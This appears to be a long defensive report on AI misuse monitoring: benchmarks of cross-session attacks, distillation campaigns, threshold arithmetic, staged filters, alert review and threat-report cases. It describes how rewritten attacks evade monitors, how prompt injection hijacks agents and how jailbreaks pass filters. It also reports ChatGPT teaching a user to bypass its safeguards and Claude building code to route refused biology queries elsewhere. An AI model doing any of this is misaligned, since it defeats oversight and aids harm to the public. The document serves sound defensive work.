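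Azarafrooz's benchmark contains 54 artificial scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work, and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals that ends with one more request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each scenario session by session, as a complete log, and as a selection of 50 messages.

A second version of the benchmark is harder because another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the attack sessions that the session-by-session reader had flagged. It tried up to six times to make each one look innocent, but had to keep the concrete details, such as file names and web addresses, that could connect sessions.

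| What the model read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work that resembles an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did surprisingly badly when it read the complete log. The log never took up more than 15% of the text the model could accept, so the model had all the evidence but overlooked it among the harmless messages. After the rewriting, the model missed six attacks in the complete log that it caught when it read the same sessions separately. A provider that keeps everything for 30 days therefore can't get a reliable verdict just by giving a language model an account's full history.

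Between them, the three readings caught 21 of the 26 rewritten attacks, so combining methods may help, although their false alarms would also add up. Only one attack went undetected in its original wording in both the selected messages and the complete log. In that attack, several agents coordinated without saying so.

Azarafrooz warns that the samples are too small for precise comparisons and that the confidence intervals overlap. Every model in the experiment came from Anthropic, and nobody had tuned the prompts. Isak and Dressman reasonably object that the design relies on what users ask for, not what they obtain, and rewriting only the users' words did fool many of the readers. A checklist applied to the answers might hold up better. But Isak and Dressman didn't run Magnet on this benchmark, and several of the benchmark's attacks would be hard to turn into a list of required parts.

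### Storing ticks instead of text

A checklist of a thousand items takes 125 bytes per account, or 125 megabytes for a million accounts, whereas a compressed memory has to store the messages themselves. The provider could delete text after 30 days and keep the ticks for a year, which would let it recognise a project that advances one step every two months.

But as with summaries, a model must first read the full text of every session. The ticks are also sensitive, since leaking that an innocent chemist "has two of the five items for a weapon" would be worse than leaking most of the chemist's prompts. Once the provider has deleted the text, it can't correct mistaken ticks or fill in items that the experts add later.

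Checklist ticks could help with misuse spread across customers who store their own logs, because software could send the ticks to the provider without sending the conversations. The provider would still need a reason to combine ticks from different accounts. If an attacker uses keys stolen from a hospital and a bank, nothing in the two accounts' checklists shows that the same person caused both sets of ticks.

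### Campaigns to copy a model

Checklists are of little use against large-scale copying of a model, because each answer may be ordinary and the harm comes from collecting millions of them. The monitor has to find the accounts that work together. Older detectors such as PRADA and SEAT assume that an attacker runs the whole operation from one account, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026). The paper's detector instead compares a window of incoming traffic from many users with harmless windows from the past. This could warn a provider that copying is under way, but the provider would still have to find out which accounts were responsible.

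In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic identified each through different signals. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the coordination harder to see, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and technical infrastructure, and compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also used IP addresses and tips from other companies that had seen the same actors.

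When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch on release day, so this would be weak evidence by itself.

By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, nearly ten times the total for all three labs in February. The averages in the last column of the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

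| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 in one part of its operation | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba, but an ordinary user can easily send more than six requests a day. The content of the prompts wouldn't necessarily have exposed Moonshot either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and saving at least some of the answers, so the prompts were genuine questions from users. In such a case, the monitor has to rely on links between accounts.

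Those links may lead to a reseller instead of a lab. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers like these also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a correct link can still lead to a victim. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time.

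In October, Anthropic announced that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying and that copiers were obtaining 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures behind the drop: a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, usage caps, and charges for blocked requests. Because several measures contributed, the drop is weak evidence of how well Anthropic identifies linked accounts.

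The same applies to the false positive rate of under 0.1%, which describes the classifier. Neither news report says whether the rate is per request or per account. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. It has also published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how many honest customers it may have mistakenly linked to these campaigns.

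## Setting alert thresholds

Most monitors give each conversation or account a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more honest customers. Because honest customers far outnumber the others, a change of one percentage point in the false positive rate can determine whether reviewers can use the alerts.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

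Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which are involved in serious misuse. Its monitor checks every account once and catches 75 of the 100, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged account.

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | About 10,000 | 0.7% | About 1,680 hours |
| 0.1% | 75 | About 1,000 | 7% | 179 hours |
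| 0.01% | 75 | About 100 | 43% | 29 hours |

At 1%, one person would need about a year to read the flags, and more than 99 in 100 would be false alarms. At 0.01%, reading them would take that person no more than a week. The table keeps recall fixed for simplicity, but a real monitor usually catches less misuse when the provider raises its threshold.

In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

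where π is the share of accounts involved in misuse, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Improving recall hardly helps when misuse is this rare. If the monitor caught all 100 accounts at a false positive rate of 1%, precision would still be only 1%. For half the flags to be right, f has to be about as small as π times r, which is 0.0075% here.

### Why benchmark precision misleads

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does. The next table shows the results for a detector with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1% as the share of misuse changes.

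| Share of cases that are misuse | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 8% | 87% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% (the invented provider) | 0.7% |

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for hijacked AI agents. Attackers hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its own share.

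The researchers then tested several detectors on records of finished sessions. One scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only one in 13 flagged sessions would be an attack, and if 0.1% were, only one in 250 would be.

The same problem affects the capability checklist in *Magnet*, which has a recall of 75% and a precision of about 95%. Isak and Dressman don't say exactly how many of their 336 test scenarios were attacks, but the published figures for all three of their detectors exactly fit a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. With that split, the checklist would have caught 126 attacks and wrongly flagged six harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of 3.6%.

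At the hypothetical provider, those rates would produce 75 true flags and about 35,700 false ones. Precision would be about 0.2%, and reviewing the flags would take nearly 6,000 hours. Six errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic. But even at half that rate, precision would be below 0.5%.

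The rate of false flags also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of harmless ones designed to resemble attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a larger relative difference at Google DeepMind. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. A provider with many security firms among its customers could therefore get far more false flags than a published average suggests.

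Even a perfect test result may not show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. Another detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but with a sample that small, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. That would mean 4,000 false flags at the hypothetical provider. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false positives.

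That detector had also learned patterns specific to its dataset, where the number 2026 appeared often in harmless sessions but rarely in attacks. It did no better than chance on a different dataset.

Thresholds don't transfer reliably from one set of sessions to another. With the same decision rule, a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one collection and 31.3% in another. A provider should therefore set the threshold on its own recent traffic. Nearly all accounts are legitimate, so the provider can make a first estimate of the false positive rate without labels. If the monitor flags 1% of accounts, its false positive rate is about 1%. Adjusting the threshold can make the number of alerts manageable, but it doesn't make the monitor better at ranking misuse above honest work.

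### Cheap filters before costly ones

A provider can lower the false positive rate by checking accounts in stages, with each stage examining only the accounts the previous one passed on. Each stage can also miss some misuse, so three stages that each keep 90% of the misuse that reaches them would together keep about 73%.

| Stage | Share of legitimate accounts passed on | Legitimate accounts left | Misusing accounts left |
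|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 999,900 | 100 |
| Counts of refusals and matching fingerprints | 10% | About 100,000 | 90 |
| A small model reads summaries | 2% | About 2,000 | 81 |
| A large model reads the full text | 5% | About 100 | 73 |

Together, these stages reach a false positive rate of 0.01% and a precision of 42%, although none is especially accurate alone. The large model processes the text of about 2,000 accounts instead of a million, which saves money and exposes fewer people's conversations.

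False alarms are relatively harmless in the first stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that they only add computation, because the user doesn't notice a second check. In one version of the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier sends about 10% of traffic to a second one that uses three times as much computation. Together they use roughly half as much computation as running the second classifier on everything.

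Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one. Only the prompts in between, less than 10% of the total, go to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Each added stage also lowers recall. If each of three stages keeps 90% of the misuse that reaches it, only 73% remains after the third (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If human reviewers then recognise 90% of the misuse they see, the total drops to 66%. To keep 90% over three stages, each would have to keep about 96.5%.

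The loss is smaller if the stages tend to miss the same cases, since misuse obvious enough for the first stage to flag may also be obvious to the second. But a later stage can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped, so the first threshold should be low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier attack exercises.

Engineers also have to measure each stage on the cases that will reach it. The small model might flag 2% of ordinary accounts but 20% of the unusual ones that the first stage passes on. About 1,000 legitimate accounts would then still be flagged at the end instead of 100, and precision would fall from 42% to 7%.

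### Combining signals

A provider can also require two signals before it raises an alert, such as near-duplicates of refused prompts and a payment card shared with a banned account. If 100 of about a million accounts are misusing the system, and the signals are independent, each with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%, requiring both would flag 56 misusing accounts and about 100 legitimate ones. Compared with using one signal, precision rises from 0.7% to 36%, while recall falls from 75% to 56%.

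Signals based on similar evidence are seldom independent. Suppose 10,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to security professionals, and each signal flags half of them because they often write about break-ins. Each signal also flags about 5,000 of the other legitimate accounts, so its false positive rate is still 1%. Even if the signals are independent within each group, both will flag 2,500 of the professionals and about 25 of the other legitimate accounts. Precision is then about 2%, instead of the 36% it would be if the signals were independent across all legitimate accounts.

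The two signals should therefore draw on different kinds of evidence, such as content and payment details. Adding their scores may also work better than requiring each to pass a threshold, because overwhelming evidence of one kind can then raise an alert on its own.

### Severity and review budgets

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a missed case would do. If stopping a spammer is worth 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, ten-minute reviews are worthwhile only when at least half the flags are right. If stopping a weapons project is worth 1,000 hours, the same reviews are worthwhile even when only one flag in 6,000 is right. But that calculation leaves out the privacy of the other 5,999 customers, which is a reason to have software read more of the material before a person opens any of it.

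Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their probe by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed. This favours users less than it appears to, because the weights apply to rates, and a single missed attack changes its rate far more than a single false alarm does. With 10,000 legitimate accounts for each one involved in misuse, the same weighting would count one missed attacker as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Anyone setting weights like these should work out what they imply for individual cases.

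Staffing usually limits how many accounts a provider can review. If it can review 200 a month, it can rank all accounts by score and review the top 200. If 75 of those are misusing the system, the other 125 are false positives, a rate of about 0.0125% if there are a million legitimate accounts. This keeps the workload steady, but the score needed to trigger a review then depends on how other accounts score. A wave of 500 obvious spam accounts would fill the list and push out an account with a slightly lower score that was being used for a weapons project. Separate quotas for each type of harm prevent this.

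The provider can measure precision from the reviewers' findings without knowing how common misuse is. Recall is harder to measure because nobody reviews the accounts the monitor missed. Setting aside 20 reviews a month for randomly chosen accounts would find a misuser about once every 500 months. Those reviews would be more useful for accounts just below the threshold. If reviewers find misuse in several of those accounts, the threshold is too high.

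### Flags that come too early or too late

A low threshold can delay the response to real misuse. Suppose three reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on alerts. With a false positive rate of 1%, they need nearly 19 weeks to review all the flags. If they review them in random order, a flag for real misuse waits more than nine weeks on average. At 0.01%, they finish in less than two working days.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors flag misuse at the right moment. The benchmark, from October, contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into three to 13 requests. In others, the agent follows planted instructions. In the rest, the task is harmless or the agent refuses.

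The researchers define a harm window for each attack. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent takes the step that completes the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, the agent drafts a fake email from an IT department at message 14. At message 25, it sets out to send the email to employees. It then collects passwords from the replies and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a timely flag runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

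The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results for four of them, all running on the model Gemma 4. For each type of attack, the threshold could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Split goals: flagged at all | Split goals: flagged in the window | Planted instructions: flagged at all | Planted instructions: flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
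| The current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages that another model call picks out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

When timing is ignored, three of the four monitors catch more than 90% of the split goals, but even the best monitor raises only half its first flags in the window, and nearly all the rest come too early. The results in the window are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Setting thresholds in advance on separate transcripts lowered the in-window results for split goals by about 12 percentage points on average.

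But many of the early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent email or looking up a target's credentials, which their definition deliberately excludes. Language models also labelled where each window for a split goal opened, and two models given the same 40 transcripts marked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

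An early flag causes the most trouble in real time, where it interrupts work that may be innocent. A reviewer with a finished transcript can read on to see what happened. Early flags matter more when a project continues over several sessions, because the provider has to decide what to do about someone who may only be preparing. The benchmark doesn't test this case, since each of its attacks takes place in a single conversation.

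On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives. In after-the-fact monitoring, a large number of refused attempts, such as 297, can be useful evidence, but a single one rarely justifies a review.

Earlier warnings also tend to be less reliable. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict from an agent's preparatory steps alone whether it will later act unethically. Their predictions generally get worse as they see fewer steps. Even when they saw every step before the harmful one, no model had both high recall and high precision. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but 65% of its flags would be wrong if 8% of cases were harmful, a share the researchers took from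 studies of users' prompts.

### What a 10% budget would mean in practice

A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless transcripts would raise about 100,000 false flags if every account at the hypothetical provider had just one harmless conversation. Reviewing them would take nearly 17,000 hours. If the errors were independent, a customer with 50 harmless conversations would have a 99.5% chance of being flagged at least once.

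Pramod and colleagues report that most of their monitors have a usable threshold at a 10% limit. They also tested a 2% limit with three main monitors on both types of attack, using Gemma 4. In five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type, no threshold met the 2% limit.

When monitors score each message from 1 to 10 and give many harmless transcripts the top score, raising the threshold can't separate those transcripts from attacks that also score 10. Coarse scores also limit the choice of thresholds. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave single whole-number scores, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts with split tasks. A threshold of 10 flagged none, but it caught only 55% of the attacks. Averaging several scores for the same message gives the provider more thresholds to choose from.

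A rate of 10% would be tolerable for a first stage. But most of the better monitors in this benchmark have a language model reread the conversation after each new message, so running them on all traffic would take a lot of compute. A monitor that works after the fact could use less by reading each finished conversation once, although the benchmark doesn't show how accurate that would be.

### Harms that a late alert can still limit

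How much a delay matters depends on whether the harm is still growing when the alert comes.

| Misuse | What a late alert can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons project lasting weeks | Stop further help | The help already given |
| Copying a model through many accounts | Cut off further answers | The answers already collected |
| A stolen API key | Disable the key and warn its owner | Requests that the thief has already made |
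| Password theft by email | Warn victims, who can change their passwords | Access that the attacker has already used |
| Theft of confidential files | Warn the owner | The attacker's possession of the files |
| One answer that is dangerous by itself | Help to block the next such request | The answer |

For the first two, a lower threshold can be worth the extra reviews, since an alert on day 20 of a 90-day project comes early enough to stop most of it. For the last two, prevention depends mostly on the real-time filter, and lowering the threshold for later alerts would add false flags without preventing the harm.

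The same reasoning applies to the order in which reviewers read alerts. A provider that sorts them only by score may put an easily recognised case of spam that has already ended ahead of a less certain case of a thief still using a bank's key. Sorting by the harm another day's delay would probably cause puts the stolen key case first. It could also move a finished password theft up the list, because the victims may still have time to change their passwords.

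## Reviewing alerts and acting on them

Suppose the monitor raises an alert about account 7f3a, which belongs to a small software company. In one afternoon the account sent 300 versions of the password request, and the model answered three of them. The reviewer has to find out who sent the requests and why, and then choose a response they could still defend if their conclusion turned out to be wrong.

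Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for handling misuse: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone, disrupt it, strengthen safeguards and share the findings. Anthropic attributes activity only where the evidence allows, so it can ban an account without knowing who used it.

### From the queue to a decision

A good review queue shows the least revealing information first. For account 7f3a, that would be the suspected type of misuse, the number of near-duplicates, the filter's verdicts, the request times, and any links to other accounts. This is sometimes enough to settle an alert. If all 300 requests had been identical and exactly ten seconds apart, the cause would probably have been faulty software resending the same request, and nobody would have needed to read the customer's text.

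If the reviewer can't decide from the metadata, they ask to open particular conversations and give a reason. The system should open only those conversations, for a limited time, and record what the reviewer reads, much as Anthropic does with its 30-day store. A second person should have to approve any request to read an account's whole month of conversations.

The reviewer starts with the three answers, because they show how much harm is possible. The case is urgent if they include a working password stealer, but not if they offer only general advice on browser security. The reviewer then reads some of the refused prompts and, for balance, a random sample of the account's ordinary traffic.

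Several explanations could fit the same 300 requests.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A thief has the company's API key | An unfamiliar IP address and software, and no connection to the account's usual work |
| An employee is misusing the account | The usual address and software, with ordinary work before and after |
| The company is testing its own security | A contract that names the target, and test accounts instead of real people's passwords |
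| One of the company's own customers sent the prompts | The account runs a public chatbot, and each prompt comes with the chatbot's standard instructions |

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the action. The reviewer can disable the key after showing that someone other than its owner is probably using it, but banning the company requires evidence that the company itself was responsible. Either way, the reviewer should write down which rule the user broke, which records show it, and why the best innocent explanation fails. For serious actions, a second reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's.

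Reviewers often can't confirm a user's intent. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes two toxin research projects that could have led to either medicines or weapons, and says it is not claiming that the scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions, which is much easier to prove than intent.

### Responses by severity

| Response | A suitable case | Harm if the provider is wrong |
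|---|---|---|
| Warning | A minor first breach that may be a misunderstanding | Annoyance |
| Tighter filters for the account | Repeated probing that hasn't succeeded | More refusals of legitimate work |
| Suspension | A key that somebody has probably stolen | An outage for the customer and its users |
| Ban | Confirmed serious misuse | Long-term loss of a tool the person may need for work |
| Notice to victims | Stolen passwords or a break-in | Needless alarm |
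| Report to other companies | An operation that uses several services | Exclusion from several services at once |
| Report to the police | A credible threat to somebody's life | A police visit or an arrest |

These responses can be combined. If a thief is using account 7f3a's key, the provider should disable that key, tell the company, and leave its other keys working. If the thief has already collected passwords, the owners of those passwords need a warning too. Suspending the whole account wouldn't stop the thief any faster and could shut down the company's product.

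A real attacker who receives a warning learns that somebody is watching. Tighter filters are less obvious and can limit the harm while the reviewer investigates. But a provider that lets an attacker continue in order to learn more is responsible for any help the model gives in the meantime, so letting the attacker continue makes sense only if the filters are blocking nearly everything.

Delays in warning victims can be harmful. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group and contacted victims, authorities and other companies. A provider can warn a victim only if it knows who the victim is, and the victim's name is usually in the text of the conversation. A provider that receives only the category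 and severity of an alert can warn only its own customer.

Reports between companies can reveal misuse that one of them has missed. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50. One company's mistake can also spread to others through these reports. A shared report should include the sender's evidence and level of certainty, and the recipient should investigate before banning anyone, as Anthropic did here.

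### Appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals from people whose accounts they have closed. To make a useful appeal, the user needs to know which rule the provider thinks they broke and roughly when. If someone else misused a stolen API key, a notice that reads only "You violated our policies" gives the key's owner nothing specific to respond to. A notice that cites "attempts to obtain password-stealing software on May 6" lets the owner check their company's logs, without revealing that 20 near-duplicate requests triggered the alert.

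A reviewer who had no part in the original decision should handle the appeal. The EU's GDPR supports this for certain fully automated decisions, which the people affected can contest and have a person review. The provider also has to keep the evidence until the appeal is over, because without it innocent customers may be unable to show that the first reviewer misread a conversation.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the number of wrong bans. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 50 users appeal and 15 succeed, the provider reverses 1.5% of its bans, although 5% were wrong. To estimate the share of bans that were wrong, the provider could have a new reviewer re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

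### Turning cases into new safeguards

When a reviewer confirms that a prompt got past the filter, the provider can use that prompt to catch later attempts at the same trick.

1. Add the prompt's fingerprint to the list of known attacks. This takes minutes and catches copies and close rewordings.
2. Have a language model write many variations, with different wording and different harmful requests.
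3. Train the filter on the variations, together with harmless prompts that resemble them.
4. Check how often the new filter blocks ordinary traffic.
5. Put it into service, and run it over the stored records to find anyone who used the trick earlier.

*Rapid Response* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this approach and used it to compare five methods of adapting to new jailbreaks. The best method trained a classifier on machine-written variations of a single example of each type of jailbreak. It reduced the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 for the types it had seen and more than 15 for other types. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. The results depended heavily on the quality and number of the variations.

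In Anthropic's ASL-3 test of the same idea, the success rate of newer attacks fell about 21-fold. This is much closer to the 15-fold reduction than to the 240-fold one, as expected when attackers have had time to change their methods. False alarms also rose, so a provider that repeats the process for every new jailbreak needs to track their total.

*JailbreaksOverTime*, which uses ten months of real conversations, offers some evidence that regular updates work over a longer period. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels, without new human ones, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This works as long as jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector labels a completely new trick harmless, the example would enter the training data with that label, so human-confirmed cases remain valuable.

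Mistakes in review also affect later filters. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 40 toxicology reports from a hospital as misuse, the next filter will learn to block more reports like them.

Providers can also use confirmed cases to write rules that detect behaviour. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 accounts and a program that always requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of images. A rule that looks for this format can recognise a new account from the same operator even if the payment card and address are also new. But Anthropic has now published the format, so the operator knows what to change to avoid the rule.

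Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It used the results to update its classifiers and set its probes to detect behaviour typical of the most dangerous users. After finding several weapons projects, it also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but its September report gives no detection rates for them.

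### What threat reports show

Public threat reports are the best available evidence of what monitoring catches. One of Anthropic's cases began in May 2026, when its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The filter blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a provider that relied only on filters might have considered the matter closed.

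Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform sent traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI labs and government authorities.

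The operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform so that other companies' models received the biology questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, with editorial help from Claude. The investigation produced useful intelligence, but the bans interrupted the work only briefly.

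A network of more than 20 dating apps shows why a monitor has to compare conversations. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the deception nor the charges to users. Anthropic examined only those two weeks, so the apps may have run for much longer, and it doesn't name the signal that exposed them. It banned the accounts and sent details to other AI labs, Apple and Google.

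OpenAI's investigations have also expanded from small initial findings. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the inquiry began with AI-written social media posts and led to a wider operation built around a website. OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's content, so its logs alone could not have revealed the whole operation.

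Some operations run for more than a year before the provider bans their accounts. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an October report in which OpenAI also described an Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign's operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and offer them to news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities.

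A ban also can't stop work that no longer depends on the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models.

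These reports cover only operations that the companies caught, and the companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The reports can't show what share of misuse is detected, because nobody knows how many operations monitoring missed.

The sample probably also contains too many careless people, because careful operators are harder to identify and less likely to appear in a report. Some of the scammers in OpenAI's February report gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) uploaded a document setting out their strategy for influencing public opinion. The Iranian users Anthropic identified hid their locations with VPNs but named their institutions in conversation.

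In one broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is closer to a proper count than a selection of striking cases, but it includes only activity that Anthropic could already connect to those institutions. Anthropic also uses its biology cases to argue for retaining data and for restricting its most capable biology models to trusted users. The cases support that argument, but Anthropic selected them itself.

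### When to tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five children at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

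OpenAI decided not to refer the account to police. Its threshold for doing so was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), and it had found no sign of credible or imminent planning. A police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*.

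The attacker also evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement.

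In September, a journalist published some of the conversations. ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). British Columbia had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few days earlier. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the Guardian. The province is asking for damages and for a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. No court has yet established whether the allegations are true.

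Anthropic has reported at least one user to the police before any attack. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Florida broadcaster WINK News on a woman who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Software flagged the conversation, an Anthropic employee read it and judged the threat credible, and the company told the local police. They arrested her, and prosecutors will have to prove a charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

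The strongest argument for reporting early is that the police can combine a warning with information the provider doesn't have. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had previous contact with the police over mental health, a banned account on the gaming platform Roblox, and a record of disturbing posts elsewhere. OpenAI may have known none of this in June 2025. A threat can also be credible long before it is imminent, and banning the user removes the provider's best chance of noticing the change. Nobody can know whether a police visit that summer would have prevented the attack, but it would have given someone a chance to investigate.

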